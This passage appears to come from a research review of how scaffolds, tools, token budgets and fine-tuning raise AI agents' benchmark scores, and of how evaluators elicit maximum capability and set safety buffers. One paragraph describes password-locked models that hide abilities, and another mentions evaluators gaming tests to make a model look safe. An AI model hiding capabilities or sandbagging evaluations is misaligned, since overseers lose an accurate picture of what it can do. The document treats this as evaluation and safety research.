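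Evaluators should run each combination of model and scaffold at least twice and report the difference between scaffolds on the same tasks, with an interval. Zhang and colleagues recommend testing at least two models in at least two scaffolds, since a result from one model may reverse with another. They also propose a standard form on which evaluators describe the scaffold's tools, context management, retry rules and checks. Liu and Han have a sensible method for comparing costs. They count new input, previously processed input and output separately, and apply the same price list to every scaffold.

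The number of scaffolds tested matters most when the aim is to rank the underlying models. Hardy and colleagues used results from 22 benchmarks to estimate the reliability of rankings on a scale from 0 to 1. Rankings of complete systems, each a model with a particular scaffold, scored between 0.94 and 0.99. Rankings of the underlying models scored lower, between 0.15 and 0.84, because many benchmarks had tested them in only two or three scaffolds. Adding more similar tasks, even without limit, would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10.

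## Whether gains add up, and how they change as models improve

A coding agent combines reasoning training, a long prompt, tools and a scaffold, but most experiments measure one enhancement at a time. Davidson and colleagues left open how large the total gain is when developers combine enhancements, and how each gain changes with the model's training compute. The answer to one question depends partly on the answer to the other.

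### What multiplying would require

The simplest hypothesis is that the gains from independent enhancements multiply, so two enhancements that each raise a model's effective compute fivefold (a CEG of 5) would together raise it 25-fold.

This assumes that a CEG stays the same at every scale. If the second enhancement had a CEG of 5 on the original model but only 3 on a model with five times the compute, the two together would have a CEG of 15. It also assumes that an enhanced small model responds to further enhancement as a larger unenhanced model would. The second assumption is often wrong, because a narrow aid such as a calculator leaves the model's other weaknesses in place.

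When two enhancements fix some of the same failures, their combined gain is smaller than the sum of their separate gains. Suppose a model fails 60 of 100 problems, and a calculator and a second check of the working would each let it solve 20 of those 60. If both fix the same 20, adding the second gains nothing. If they fix different ones, the model solves 40 more problems, and if the overlap is random, it solves about 33 more. Enhancements can also interfere with each other, as when solved examples lowered o1-preview's score.

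Complementary enhancements together give more than the product of their separate gains. For example, generating 100 solutions is of little use without a verifier to choose among them, and a verifier has nothing to choose from if the model writes only one. Cobbe and colleagues measured a large gain from combining the two.

A ceiling on scores reduces the gain in points even when the compute gains multiply fully. On the S-shaped curve used earlier, with a maximum of 100% and a steepness of 0.5, a model at 50% would reach 69% with five times the compute and 83% with 25 times. The second fivefold increase adds 14 points, compared with 19 for the first, even though the two gains don't overlap. A shrinking gain in points is therefore weak evidence that improvements overlap, unless the score is well below the ceiling.

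### AlphaCode's six additions

The best-known test of cumulative gains comes from AlphaCode, a DeepMind system for programming contests. In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) added six techniques, one after another, to a plain fine-tuned model. With 1,000 candidate programs and ten submissions per problem, the share of problems solved rose from 6.7% to 12.2%.

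Some of the steps added nothing, and most of the rise came from two changes to the fine-tuning. One trained the model on both correct and incorrect programs, labelled as such. The other, called GOLD, gave more weight to solutions to which the model already assigned a high probability, so the model could concentrate on one good approach instead of imitating every approach in the data. The last step, clustering, groups programs that behave alike so that the ten submissions aren't near-copies of each other. It made no clear difference with 1,000 candidates but did help with a million.

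Davidson and colleagues estimate that the whole package has a CEG of about 6. It required less than 0.5% of the training compute and less than doubled the cost per use. If all six techniques had contributed equally and their gains had multiplied, each would have had a CEG of only about 1.35. Six techniques with CEGs of 5 each would have multiplied to a combined CEG of more than 15,000.

A cumulative table can't fully settle whether the gains multiply, because it shows only what each technique adds to those before it. A technique that adds nothing might be useless, might duplicate an earlier one, or might help a later one work. Li and colleagues would have needed 64 versions of the model to test every combination of six techniques.

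### Adding parts to one scaffold

More recently, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured parts of a scaffold both separately and together in *Beyond the Model*. They started with the bare mini-SWE-agent, added parts that they could switch on and off, and tested the resulting agents on the 200 tasks of ProgramBench. In each task, the agent receives a working program without its source code and has to write a new program that behaves the same way.

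The parts included tools for reading, writing, editing and finding files, a planning list, and context compression. "Skills" were short guides, for example on fixing build errors, that the model could load on demand. The parts also included two kinds of subagent. General subagents had ordinary software roles, such as architecture design or test writing. Task-specific ones studied the original program's behaviour, compared it with the new program's, and reviewed the submission.

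| Setup | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 42.88 | 45.14 |
| with file tools | +4.57 | +3.54 |
| with task-specific subagents | +5.91 | +4.46 |
| with planning | small gain | small gain |
| with skills | gain | larger gain |
| with general subagents | loss | loss |
| with context compression | −4.86 | −3.85 |
| with all of these | +7.37 | +6.21 |
| OpenCode instead | +8.80 | +7.34 |
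| Claude Code instead | +9.45 | +7.62 |

For Qwen, file tools and task-specific subagents, the two best parts, would have added 10.48 points if their gains had added up. All the parts together added 7.37. Scores were near 50%, so a ceiling can't explain the shortfall. It could come from overlap between the parts, or from the two parts in the full set that hurt on their own. Subtracting only the loss from context compression, one of those two, would lower the expected total to 5.62, which is less than Qwen actually gained. The gains from the two best parts might therefore add up fully. A run with only those two would have answered the question, but Hu and colleagues did not report one.

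At least one part, context compression, seems from the logs to have behaved differently when combined with the others. Qwen took an average of 62 steps per task with compression alone, instead of 104, but 134 with everything switched on. Hu and colleagues think compression hurt because it removed requirements and debugging details that the agent needed later. With compression alone, the agent also did much less work before stopping, which didn't happen in the full scaffold. So the loss of 4.86 points may not carry over to the full scaffold, and adding up single effects isn't a safe way to predict the effect of a combination.

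Two of the tasks show how the full scaffold helped. One was to rebuild jq, a program for processing data files. In mini-SWE-agent, Qwen ran the original program 133 times to see what it did, and its own version passed 25% of the tests. In the full scaffold, it ran the original 43 times and passed 68%. On calcurse, a calendar program, Qwen explored too little in mini-SWE-agent. It ran the original only three times before writing its own version, which passed 62% of the tests. In the full scaffold, it ran the original 45 times first and passed 75%. These cases fit the idea that the scaffold made exploration more sensible, although they were picked as illustrations.

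Part of the gain may be specific to this benchmark. The best single addition was a set of subagents designed to copy an existing program's behaviour, while the general subagents lowered the score. Largely the same parts helped both models, but Hu and colleagues give no margins of error, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

### The same scaffolds across ten models

Hu and colleagues also looked at how a scaffold's value changes with the model. They first used published results from the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard to compare mini-SWE-agent with three more elaborate scaffolds.

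| Scaffold | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 4 Sonnet | Claude 4 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 52.8% | 64.9% | 67.6% |
| SWE-agent | +9.6 | +4.1 | no result |
| OpenHands | +13.6 | +5.5 | no result |
| Tools | +10.4 | +7.5 | +5.6 |

The gains shrink as models improve, partly because better models leave fewer failures to fix. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed 47% of the tasks using mini-SWE-agent, and Claude 4 Sonnet failed 35%. The Tools scaffold removed about a fifth of those failures with each model. OpenHands removed 29% of them with the older model and 16% with the newer one, so its gain shrank by more than the drop in failures explains. But these results are leaderboard entries, and their test conditions differ.

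Their own experiment was better controlled. They ran five Qwen and five DeepSeek models in mini-SWE-agent and in OpenCode on the same 300 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. For Qwen, OpenCode's advantage fell from 6 percentage points with the weakest model to 2.67 with the strongest. For DeepSeek, the advantage was small with R1, larger with the models in between, and almost zero with V4-Pro, which solved 34.3% of tasks in OpenCode and 33.7% in mini-SWE-agent.

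These differences come from small numbers of tasks. Six points is 18 tasks, 2.67 points is eight, and the last DeepSeek gap is two. Liu and Han needed 445 tasks for a good chance of detecting a five-point difference, so the decline within the Qwen family could be luck. But the decline agrees with the leaderboard results and with Harness-Bench, another comparison of scaffolds. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) cites Harness-Bench as showing that weaker models are more sensitive to the scaffold.

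On open-ended work the pattern reversed, and OpenCode helped the stronger models more. Hu and colleagues repeated the test on 70 ProgramBench tasks and on the 54 tasks of GitTaskBench, in which an agent must work out how to use an existing code repository to reach a goal. On ProgramBench, only the newest models, such as Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, consistently did better with OpenCode. On GitTaskBench, the benefit began with Qwen3.6-Max in the Qwen family and DeepSeek-V3.1 in the DeepSeek family.

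The contrast is clearest within a single model, Qwen3.7-Max, which gained 2.67 points on issue repair and 8.80 on the full ProgramBench when moved from mini-SWE-agent to OpenCode. The two benchmarks grade work differently, so the gains aren't strictly comparable. Still, a scaffold that seems nearly unnecessary for a strong model on one kind of task can be quite useful on another, so it is too simple to say that scaffolds matter less for better models.

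All ten models ran with their reasoning mode off. With it on, the models might have done some of the planning themselves, and the gains could have been different.

### Native and generic scaffolds

Another approach is to measure how much worse a model performs outside its developer's scaffold. *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (micjm, 2026) reanalysed a comparison by Ramp, a business software company. Ramp had run 13 models on coding tasks, both in their native scaffolds and in a generic one with only a command line. The table shows the three largest and the three smallest losses. The index is Artificial Analysis's combined score for general ability.

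| Model | Index | Native | Generic | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 52.4% | 42.6% | −9.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 42 | 70.4% | 60.6% | −9.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 35 | 64.4% | 55.4% | −9.0 |
| Muse Wonder | 41 | 58.6% | 57.8% | −0.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 62 | 73.4% | 73.0% | −0.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 | 67.8% | 71.2% | +3.4 |

The two Claude models lost almost nothing, and across all 13 models, those with a higher index tended to lose less. The trend explains about 30% of the variation, and one at least this strong would appear by chance about 5% of the time if there were no real relationship. This evidence is only suggestive. GPT-6.1 Terra and Muse Wonder have almost the same index, yet one lost 9.8 points and the other 0.8. The developer may matter as much as the model's ability, since the two strongest models in the table both come from Anthropic. Arjmandi also found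 no clear native advantage for an earlier Claude model, but found none for GPT-5.5 either.

One result from September 2026 goes strongly against the trend. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard scaffold. In a scaffold adapted to OpenAI's models, it scored 98.6% according to Huxiu's *AI竞争胜负手转向Harness* (2026), or 99.9% according to Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), and cost about a third less to run. By either figure, one of the strongest models available scored more than 35 points lower in the standard scaffold. The model and that scaffold may have been poorly connected, as in the coding experiments, but the result shows that even a strong model's score can depend heavily on its scaffold.

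### The case against fixed workflows

A native scaffold could also hold a strong model back. Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Freehand* that most scaffolds fix too many decisions before the model has seen the task. These scaffolds prescribe a way of working in their prompts, set fixed time limits on tools, and compress the context whenever it reaches a set length. Zeng and colleagues say these rules support weaker models but restrict the strongest ones.

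Microsoft's scaffold, Freehand, has a prompt of about 200 words and a single tool, the command line. The model chooses a time limit for each command and edits its own record of the work to keep what may be useful later. After every turn, a meter shows the model the size of its context, the tokens used, the cost and the elapsed time (Faisal, 2026, *Microsoft's Freehand Beats Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI*). Freehand's fixed instructions take up about 350 tokens, compared with 8,500 in Claude Code and 15,100 in Codex.

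Zeng and colleagues tested the Freehand scaffold with GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon in 11 combinations of model and benchmark. It beat the developer's own scaffold in all 11, by an average of 5.1 points and at 49% lower cost. The largest margin was on OSWorld 2.1, a test of desktop computer use, where GPT-6 Astra scored 76.2% in Freehand at $3.96 a task and 68.3% in Codex, its developer's scaffold, at $14.94. The developers' scaffolds did better with lower-tier models.

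Eleven wins out of 11 are hard to attribute to chance, and the reversal with weaker models is what the crutch-and-cage argument predicts. But Zeng and colleagues designed the winning scaffold, Freehand, themselves. They also changed the prompt, tools, time limits and memory together, so the comparison with Codex or Claude Code can't show which change mattered. Freehand also beat another command-line scaffold, and this comparison is more informative because that scaffold also had a single tool but kept a fixed workflow and fixed time limits.

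Freehand also adds the meter and the model's control over its own memory, which many scaffolds lack. Some of its advantage could come from these additions rather than the missing rules. The results support giving strong models more control, but they don't show that such models need no scaffold.

A small test shows how a fixed rule can do harm. In *The harness that decides least wins*, Alfred and Bob (2026) gave Claude Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5.5 a build that took 35 seconds. In a scaffold that stopped every command after 20 seconds, the models succeeded in one of four attempts. When they could choose the limit, they succeeded in all four. The smaller model benefited from the freedom too, so this test didn't reproduce the reversal. But both models passed every other task in both scaffolds, so the tasks were too easy to show whether a weaker model needs more structure.

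### Why the value of an aid changes

At least three mechanisms could produce these patterns, and they can operate together.

A model may need a minimum ability before it can use an aid. This is the usual explanation for why chain of thought didn't help the smallest PaLM model. Something similar may have happened to DeepSeek-R1 on issue repair, where it took about 18 steps per task in mini-SWE-agent but only nine in OpenCode, which has more tools and longer instructions. Stronger models used OpenCode's tools heavily. Qwen3.7-Max made 72 tool calls per task there, compared with 40 for Qwen3-Max, in about the same number of steps.

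Later training may also make an aid unnecessary, as reasoning training did with the instruction to think step by step. *The Evolution of the Agent Harness* (McAteer, 2026) describes a cycle in which models learn to do what the scaffold used to do and engineers then delete those parts. Hu and colleagues suspect that developers have trained their models so heavily on issue repair that the models no longer need much help with it, which would explain why OpenCode's advantage faded on that task but not on the newer benchmarks. They had no access to the training data, so this is a guess.

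*AgentOrch* (2026) offers more direct evidence that training can replace part of a scaffold. It compared models that choose each action after seeing the last result with models that write the whole workflow in advance. Training five models to plan in advance raised the accuracy of their workflows by 12 points on average. Working step by step was still more accurate, so training provided only part of its benefit. The gap between the two methods was smaller in the newest generation of models but not consistently smaller in larger models, which suggests that changes in training narrowed it more than size did.

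Absorption can make a model more dependent on a scaffold as well as less. *Finding the Right Fit* cites experiments in which training with the scaffold in mind improved agents even on unfamiliar tasks, while agents trained in a minimal scaffold got much worse when their tools changed. A model that does badly in a generic scaffold may have been trained in a way that suits a different one. The losses in Ramp's comparison could therefore reflect how each developer trained its models rather than how much help the models need.

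Finally, better models take on harder tasks, and harder tasks create a use for new aids. For example, a subagent that compares two versions of a program wasn't useful when models couldn't write the program. The gain from a particular aid on a particular task then falls over time, but the gain from the best current aids on the hardest feasible tasks doesn't have to. The evaluator in Anthropic's application builder is an example of this pattern.

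### An experiment to separate them

Comparing existing models can't separate these mechanisms, because newer models are usually more capable and have also had more relevant training. An experiment would have to vary capability and relevant training independently. Researchers could take base models of several sizes from one family and train two versions of each with equal compute, one on the kind of task the aid is meant to help with and the other on something unrelated. They would then test both versions on the same tasks, with and without the aid, at several levels of difficulty.

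| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Minimum ability | The aid helps only above a certain level of ability, with or without the relevant practice |
| Absorption | With relevant practice, the score without the aid catches up with the score with it; without such practice, the gap remains |
| Harder tasks | The gain disappears on old tasks but persists on tasks that each model solves about half the time unaided |

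The same experiment could test whether gains multiply if it included two aids. Each model would be tested with neither aid, with each one alone, and with both. Plain models of several sizes would provide the curve for converting the scores into CEGs. The number of combinations to test grows quickly with the number of aids, but even one pair tested at three sizes would provide more evidence about additivity than AlphaCode's table does.

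### Predicting gains from existing models

Observational scaling laws are meant to predict such changes without training new models. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) found that three underlying measures of ability accounted for nearly all the variation in benchmark scores across about 100 public models. Within a model family, each measure rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Families differ in how much ability they get from the same compute, but the method assumes that equally able models from different families will do about equally well on a new task.

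With a single measure of ability, S, the calculation looks like this:

S = θ·ln(C) + ν

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α + β·S

Here C is training compute, θ and ν describe the model family, and p is the share of tasks solved. The second line is an S-shaped curve, in which α and β depend on the task. To predict the effect of an enhancement, researchers fit this curve to the weaker models' results twice, once with the enhancement and once without, and extend both curves to stronger models. The predicted gain is the distance between the two curves. Ruan and colleagues used this approach for chain of thought and majority voting, and they report that weaker models' results could predict the effects on stronger ones.

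The two slopes determine how the gain changes. If β is the same in both fits and the enhancement only raises α, by an amount δ, the CEG is the same at every scale:

CEG = e^(δ / (βθ))

The gain in percentage points still depends on the model's starting score. With δ = 1, a model that solves 2% of the tasks rises to about 5%, one that solves 50% rises to 73%, and one that solves 95% rises to 98%. An enhancement with a constant CEG can therefore look valuable when tested on average models but useless on weak models and the strongest ones. The CEG grows with ability if the enhancement makes the slope steeper and shrinks if it makes the slope flatter.

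This explains only part of what Hu and colleagues saw. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved about a third of the issue-repair tasks, and at that score a constant CEG should add close to its largest number of points, yet the model gained almost nothing from OpenCode. Faulty tasks lower the highest score a model can realistically reach on SWE-bench Pro, but not to anywhere near a third.

The method also assumes that future models will resemble past ones. If a developer trains its next model on the aid itself, or on the tasks the aid helps with, the new model will depart from the old curves. Absorption is a change of this kind. The method is harder to apply to scaffolds than to prompts, because the fit between a particular model and a particular scaffold matters so much. micjm's trend line is a simple version of the method that uses one measure of ability for 13 models, and it would predict nearly identical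 losses for GPT-6.1 Terra and Muse Wonder.

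## Evaluators' attempts to find the most a model can do

Predictions based on older models can be wrong, so developers and governments also test each new model directly. When testing for safety, they need to know the most the model could do with a skilled user, and a score from ordinary settings may be much lower. Evaluators therefore try better prompts, tools, scaffolds, fine-tuning and larger budgets before they report a result, a process they call elicitation.

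### What a failed test means

A score is usually a lower bound on what a model can do. A model that solves a task without cheating or having seen the answer can do that task, but one that fails might still succeed with a different setup.

METR, a research non-profit that tests AI agents, sorts agents' failures into three groups in its elicitation guidelines (2024). Spurious failures have an easy fix that would work on almost any task. For example, the scaffold might cut off the instructions, or the model might submit an answer without checking it despite having plenty of budget left. Real failures have no obvious fix, such as when a model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept. Tradeoffs are failures whose fix would make the agent worse at other tasks. For example, an agent that runs out of tokens because it checks every step could check less, but would then make more mistakes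 on other tasks.

METR recommends correcting spurious failures even during the final test, or counting those runs as successes. It says real failures should count against the model if they remain after a good-faith effort to remove them during preparation. METR describes these recommendations as informed guesses, since it had not yet run a full evaluation this way or confirmed that failures can be cleanly separated into spurious and real.

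A model can also have an ability that its training has hidden. *The Elicitation Game* studied models trained to reveal certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password, and tested ways to bring out those abilities without it. Fine-tuning worked best, and combinations of prompting techniques worked reasonably well. But when the abilities were hidden with a stronger method called circuit breaking, only fine-tuning and training the model not to refuse worked. An evaluator who can only send prompts to a model could therefore miss hidden abilities.

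Even perfect elicitation covers only the techniques known at the time. An evaluator who tested GPT-4o at its release in May 2024, with every technique then in public use, would have missed the gain from reasoning training. That gain appeared four months later in o1, which OpenAI probably built from GPT-4o. A developer that keeps the weights private can test each new version before releasing it. If the weights are public or stolen, anyone who has them can apply later techniques, and the developer can't withdraw the model.

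### METR's tests on fixed models

In a separate study, METR (2024) measured how much elicitation adds to one pretrained model, GPT-4. It tested agents on 195 fairly easy tasks in 12 groups. Some involved programming, repairing a server or building a simple web service, but question answering and estimation made up more than half of the weighted score. Each attempt could use up to 500,000 tokens, and the agents had stopped improving by that point.

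| Version of GPT-4 | Scaffold | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Simple loop, with sample agent behaviour in the prompt | 5% ± 2 |
| June 2023 release, after OpenAI's post-training | Simple loop | 30% ± 6 |
| June 2023 release | More tools, and a second model choosing among eight possible actions at each step | 38% ± 6 |

OpenAI's post-training added about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold. METR's own work, which included training a second model on 8,947 human ratings of actions, added only 8 points, and that gain could have been due to chance. Two well-known open-source agents, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's simple loop with the same model.

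The 25-point gain may be too high because METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model. METR also chose tasks that it expected agents of this strength to complete sometimes, which tends to widen the differences between them. The 8-point gain may be too low because METR had limited access to fine-tuning and left out several obvious techniques.

METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to improve an agent dramatically once its developer has fine-tuned it competently. That seems right for the kinds of prompts and scaffolds METR tried. But the conclusion failed as a forecast about enhancements in general when o1 appeared six months later.

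Commercial scaffolds have improved greatly since then, so METR's own scaffolds might now be limiting models' performance. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested this. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The paper compared Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in a simple ReAct loop, and GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, a METR scaffold in which several copies of the model propose and rate each action.

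Neither commercial scaffold was clearly better. When METR resampled its results many times to see how often the order changed, Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of the samples, almost a tie, and Codex in 14.5%. Quadrupling the token budget for Opus in Claude Code barely changed the result. METR also read transcripts of tasks on which the commercial scaffolds had done unusually badly. It found that the scoring code had rejected some correct answers because of stray spaces or line breaks, and rescored those runs.

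Some of the remaining mistakes came from using a product outside its normal setting. For example, GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering further help when there was no user. METR thinks that better prompts could improve both products moderately, and that the GPT-5-Codex model might have suited Codex better than GPT-5 did. The result fits the small differences between finished scaffolds in most of the controlled experiments, but it covers only two models, both from 2025.

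### Scores that rise with the budget

A tester also has to decide when to stop an attempt. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that common limits end cybersecurity attempts too early. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, reports tests with the security company Irregular. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt and compressed the context so agents could keep working. Agents solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

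Success rose by roughly the same amount each time the budget doubled, so each further gain cost more than the last. A single attempt was still affordable, at about $10 on average and $60 at most, but repeating many tasks several times is expensive. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, another AISI study, found the same steady rise on two simulated networks, with no plateau.

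The pattern is less general outside cybersecurity. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six OpenAI and Anthropic models on five other benchmarks with one scaffold. They raised the budget far above the usual level, compressed the context and let the models submit answers repeatedly.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Raised to | Average gain in points |
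|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath, hard mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, command-line tasks | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, software repair | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench Hard, medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains varied greatly between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The size of the gain also depends on the starting budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. The table shows almost no gain on them because some published tests of those benchmarks already allow far more than 1 million tokens.

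Repeated submission accounts for part of the improvement. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 submissions per attempt and counted the attempt as successful if any of them was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submission added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was right and 9.3 points when it wasn't. The larger gain is realistic for tasks that provide feedback, such as writing a program that either runs or crashes, but a person asking a hard factual question usually can't tell the model whether its answer is right. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or last submission in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks.

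Newer models generally gained more from large token budgets. They solved harder tasks more reliably, but didn't use fewer tokens as consistently. Testing with a fixed budget can therefore underestimate new models more than old ones. On AISI's cyber tasks, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' estimated time horizon at 80% success from about 2 hours to 14. The estimated trend among models of the past year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget, so the budget affects both how capable models seem and how fast they seem to be improving.

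### Held-out tasks

Elicitation can also make a score too high. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts on the same 50 tasks, and every prompt has a 50% chance of solving each task. The best prompt will score about 63% on average, by luck alone. It would score about 50% on new tasks, so the inflated score is no longer a lower bound on what the model can do.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends dividing tasks into three sets so that some are held back for the final test (*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, 2026). Evaluators explore the model's behaviour on two to five tasks, tune their methods on 70–80%, and use the remaining 20–30% only once, for the reported score. The network calls tuning on the final test data one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

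With 100 tasks, this leaves only 20 to 30 for the final score, so the margin of error is large. The network treats the percentages as a rule of thumb and notes that a large benchmark needs a smaller share for tuning. According to METR, a much higher score on the practice tasks than on the held-out ones suggests that the evaluator has overfitted. A score that drops after the evaluator removes or repeats runs suggests that someone is gaming the test to make the model look safe.

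AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* applies similar rules to the institute's own research. Its checklist requires a suitable baseline, a planned analysis and a pilot study, and it warns against leaks between practice and test data. Researchers record which techniques failed as well as which worked, so that colleagues don't repeat the failures. The checklist also covers prompts, tools and fixing obvious failures, though AISI regards part of this work as a craft whose norms are still developing.

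### Fine-tuning for the worst case

A developer that plans to publish a model's weights has to assume that others will fine-tune them, including to remove refusals. The most direct way to test what this could produce is for the developer to fine-tune the model first and measure the result. OpenAI did this before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then compared it with other models on tests of dangerous capabilities.

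The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored below o3, OpenAI's closed model, which OpenAI had placed below its "High" risk level in both areas. The fine-tuned model scored slightly higher than other open models on some biology tests but did not advance the frontier much. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

OpenAI's attempt to find the most the model can do is better evidence than a test of the model as released, because few outsiders have OpenAI's experience or computing power. But it estimates the worst case only as of 2025, for two areas of risk and with the training methods OpenAI knew then. Someone who downloaded the weights can also use techniques invented later.

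### How large a safety buffer has to be

A safety buffer is the gap between the highest test score a developer will accept and the score at which the model would be dangerous. In METR's (2024) evaluation protocol for using one, the evaluator measures the model, adjusts the score for what could happen after the decision to release or use it, and compares the adjusted score with the threshold. The adjustment depends on the decision, since publishing the weights allows more changes than using the model inside the company.

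For example, suppose that experts consider a model dangerous at 60% on some test, and that each tenfold increase in effective compute adds 20 points. If enhancements multiply effective compute by *g* each year and the model has to stay safe for *t* years, then

highest acceptable score = 60 − 20 · *t* · log₁₀(*g*)

At 3× a year, the margin for one year is 20 × 0.48, or about 9.5 points, so the model may score at most 50.5%. The next table gives the limit for other assumptions.

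| Assumed gain per year | Safe for six months | Safe for one year | Safe for three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 55% | 50% | 31% |
| 4× | 54% | 48% | 24% |
| 10× | 50% | 40% | 0% |
| 40× | 44% | 28% | No model passes |

The assumed gain changes the limit by 11 points over six months, and over three years it determines whether any useful model could pass. These limits are also valid only if the first test measured everything the model could already do. An evaluator who suspects that the test fell short by 8 points, as large as the gain from METR's scaffolding, would have to subtract those points from the limit as well.

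The last three rates come from a forecast that Lifland and colleagues built on their adjusted CEGs. They combined the techniques within each of five categories, then multiplied the five totals, with the smaller ones counting for progressively less:

total CEG = C₁ · C₂^0.6 · C₃^0.36 · C₄^0.216 · C₅^0.13

By late 2023, their totals were 169 for data, 161 for solution choice, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolding and 16 for tools. The formula combines these into roughly 45,000, whereas multiplying them would have given about 860 million. Their line through the totals since 2020 rises about tenfold a year.

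The constant 0.6 is Lifland and colleagues' guess about how well enhancements combine. With 0.3, the rate falls to about 4× a year, and with 0.8 it rises to 40×. Other parts of the calculation are also questionable. The total for data jumps from 30 to 134 when they add a technique that, by their own rule, should have added nothing. The verifier and LATS both exceed the limit they set on inference cost, 100 times that of the plain model. They ask readers not to take the resulting number too seriously.

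The techniques behind this trend also appeared alongside better and better base models, whereas a buffer has to cover improvements to a published model that stays the same. Lifland and colleagues expect diminishing returns on a fixed model. They doubt that any enhancement could make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming. If they are right, GPT-2's total CEG on that task would be capped below 10,000, and a trend of tenfold a year would pass that cap in four years. The three-year limits in the table are therefore probably too strict at the higher rates, though nobody has measured by how much.

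The figure of 3× a year comes from a footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes. Anthropic multiplied its estimates of yearly growth in frontier training compute (4.2×) and yearly gains from better algorithms (2.8×) by an "informal estimate" of 3× for post-training enhancements, which gave about 35× a year. It used this result to define a doubling in the pace of AI progress, so the 3× was not meant as a measured safety margin.

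### What company policies ask for

Anthropic's policies have moved from fixed rules towards written arguments about risk. The 2024 version required Anthropic to check regularly whether a model needed a new comprehensive assessment, which it did if six months had passed or effective compute had grown more than fourfold. A later version, from May 2025, required Anthropic to assess whether a model was unlikely to reach a danger threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". If Anthropic couldn't show this, it had to treat the model as having crossed the threshold. The later version doesn't set a number for this safety buffer, so its size depends on what counts as surprising.

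Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, centers on a safety roadmap and risk reports, and sets rules for external review. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account of the third version, acknowledges that the policy moved away from the feel of "hard commitments". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that the company's models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

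Anthropic has since declared one threshold met before a tested model reached it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in a November filing that it had met its threshold for AI doubling the pace of AI progress. The company based this on expected future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Using a forecast in this way has the same purpose as a buffer.

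In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR used an aggressive extrapolation of the model's time horizon over six months and judged that further development would pose low risk if trends held. METR could not rule out a sudden break in the trend, and it relied partly on OpenAI's own statements about elicitation.

Some companies are considering limits based on pretraining instead. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed common limits that use pretraining loss, a measure of how well a base model predicts text, and other measurements. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea but points out that pretraining loss does not depend on later reinforcement learning. A limit on loss alone would therefore miss any gain from reasoning training.

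### When to stop, and whether buffers are worth it

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, observes that there will always be some way to improve a model's performance on a task, so elicitation has no natural stopping point. Evaluators could put in more effort than an attacker would, but Google DeepMind considers that likely too conservative and a poor use of resources. It leaves open how much effort is appropriate.

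Evaluators have proposed several practical rules for when to stop. METR would stop once the spurious failures are gone and evaluators have worked on either every major type of failure or the five most important ones. The evaluators should then be able to say that they know of no easy way for another team to do much better. A second team can test that claim by trying to do better, so this rule is easier to check than most.

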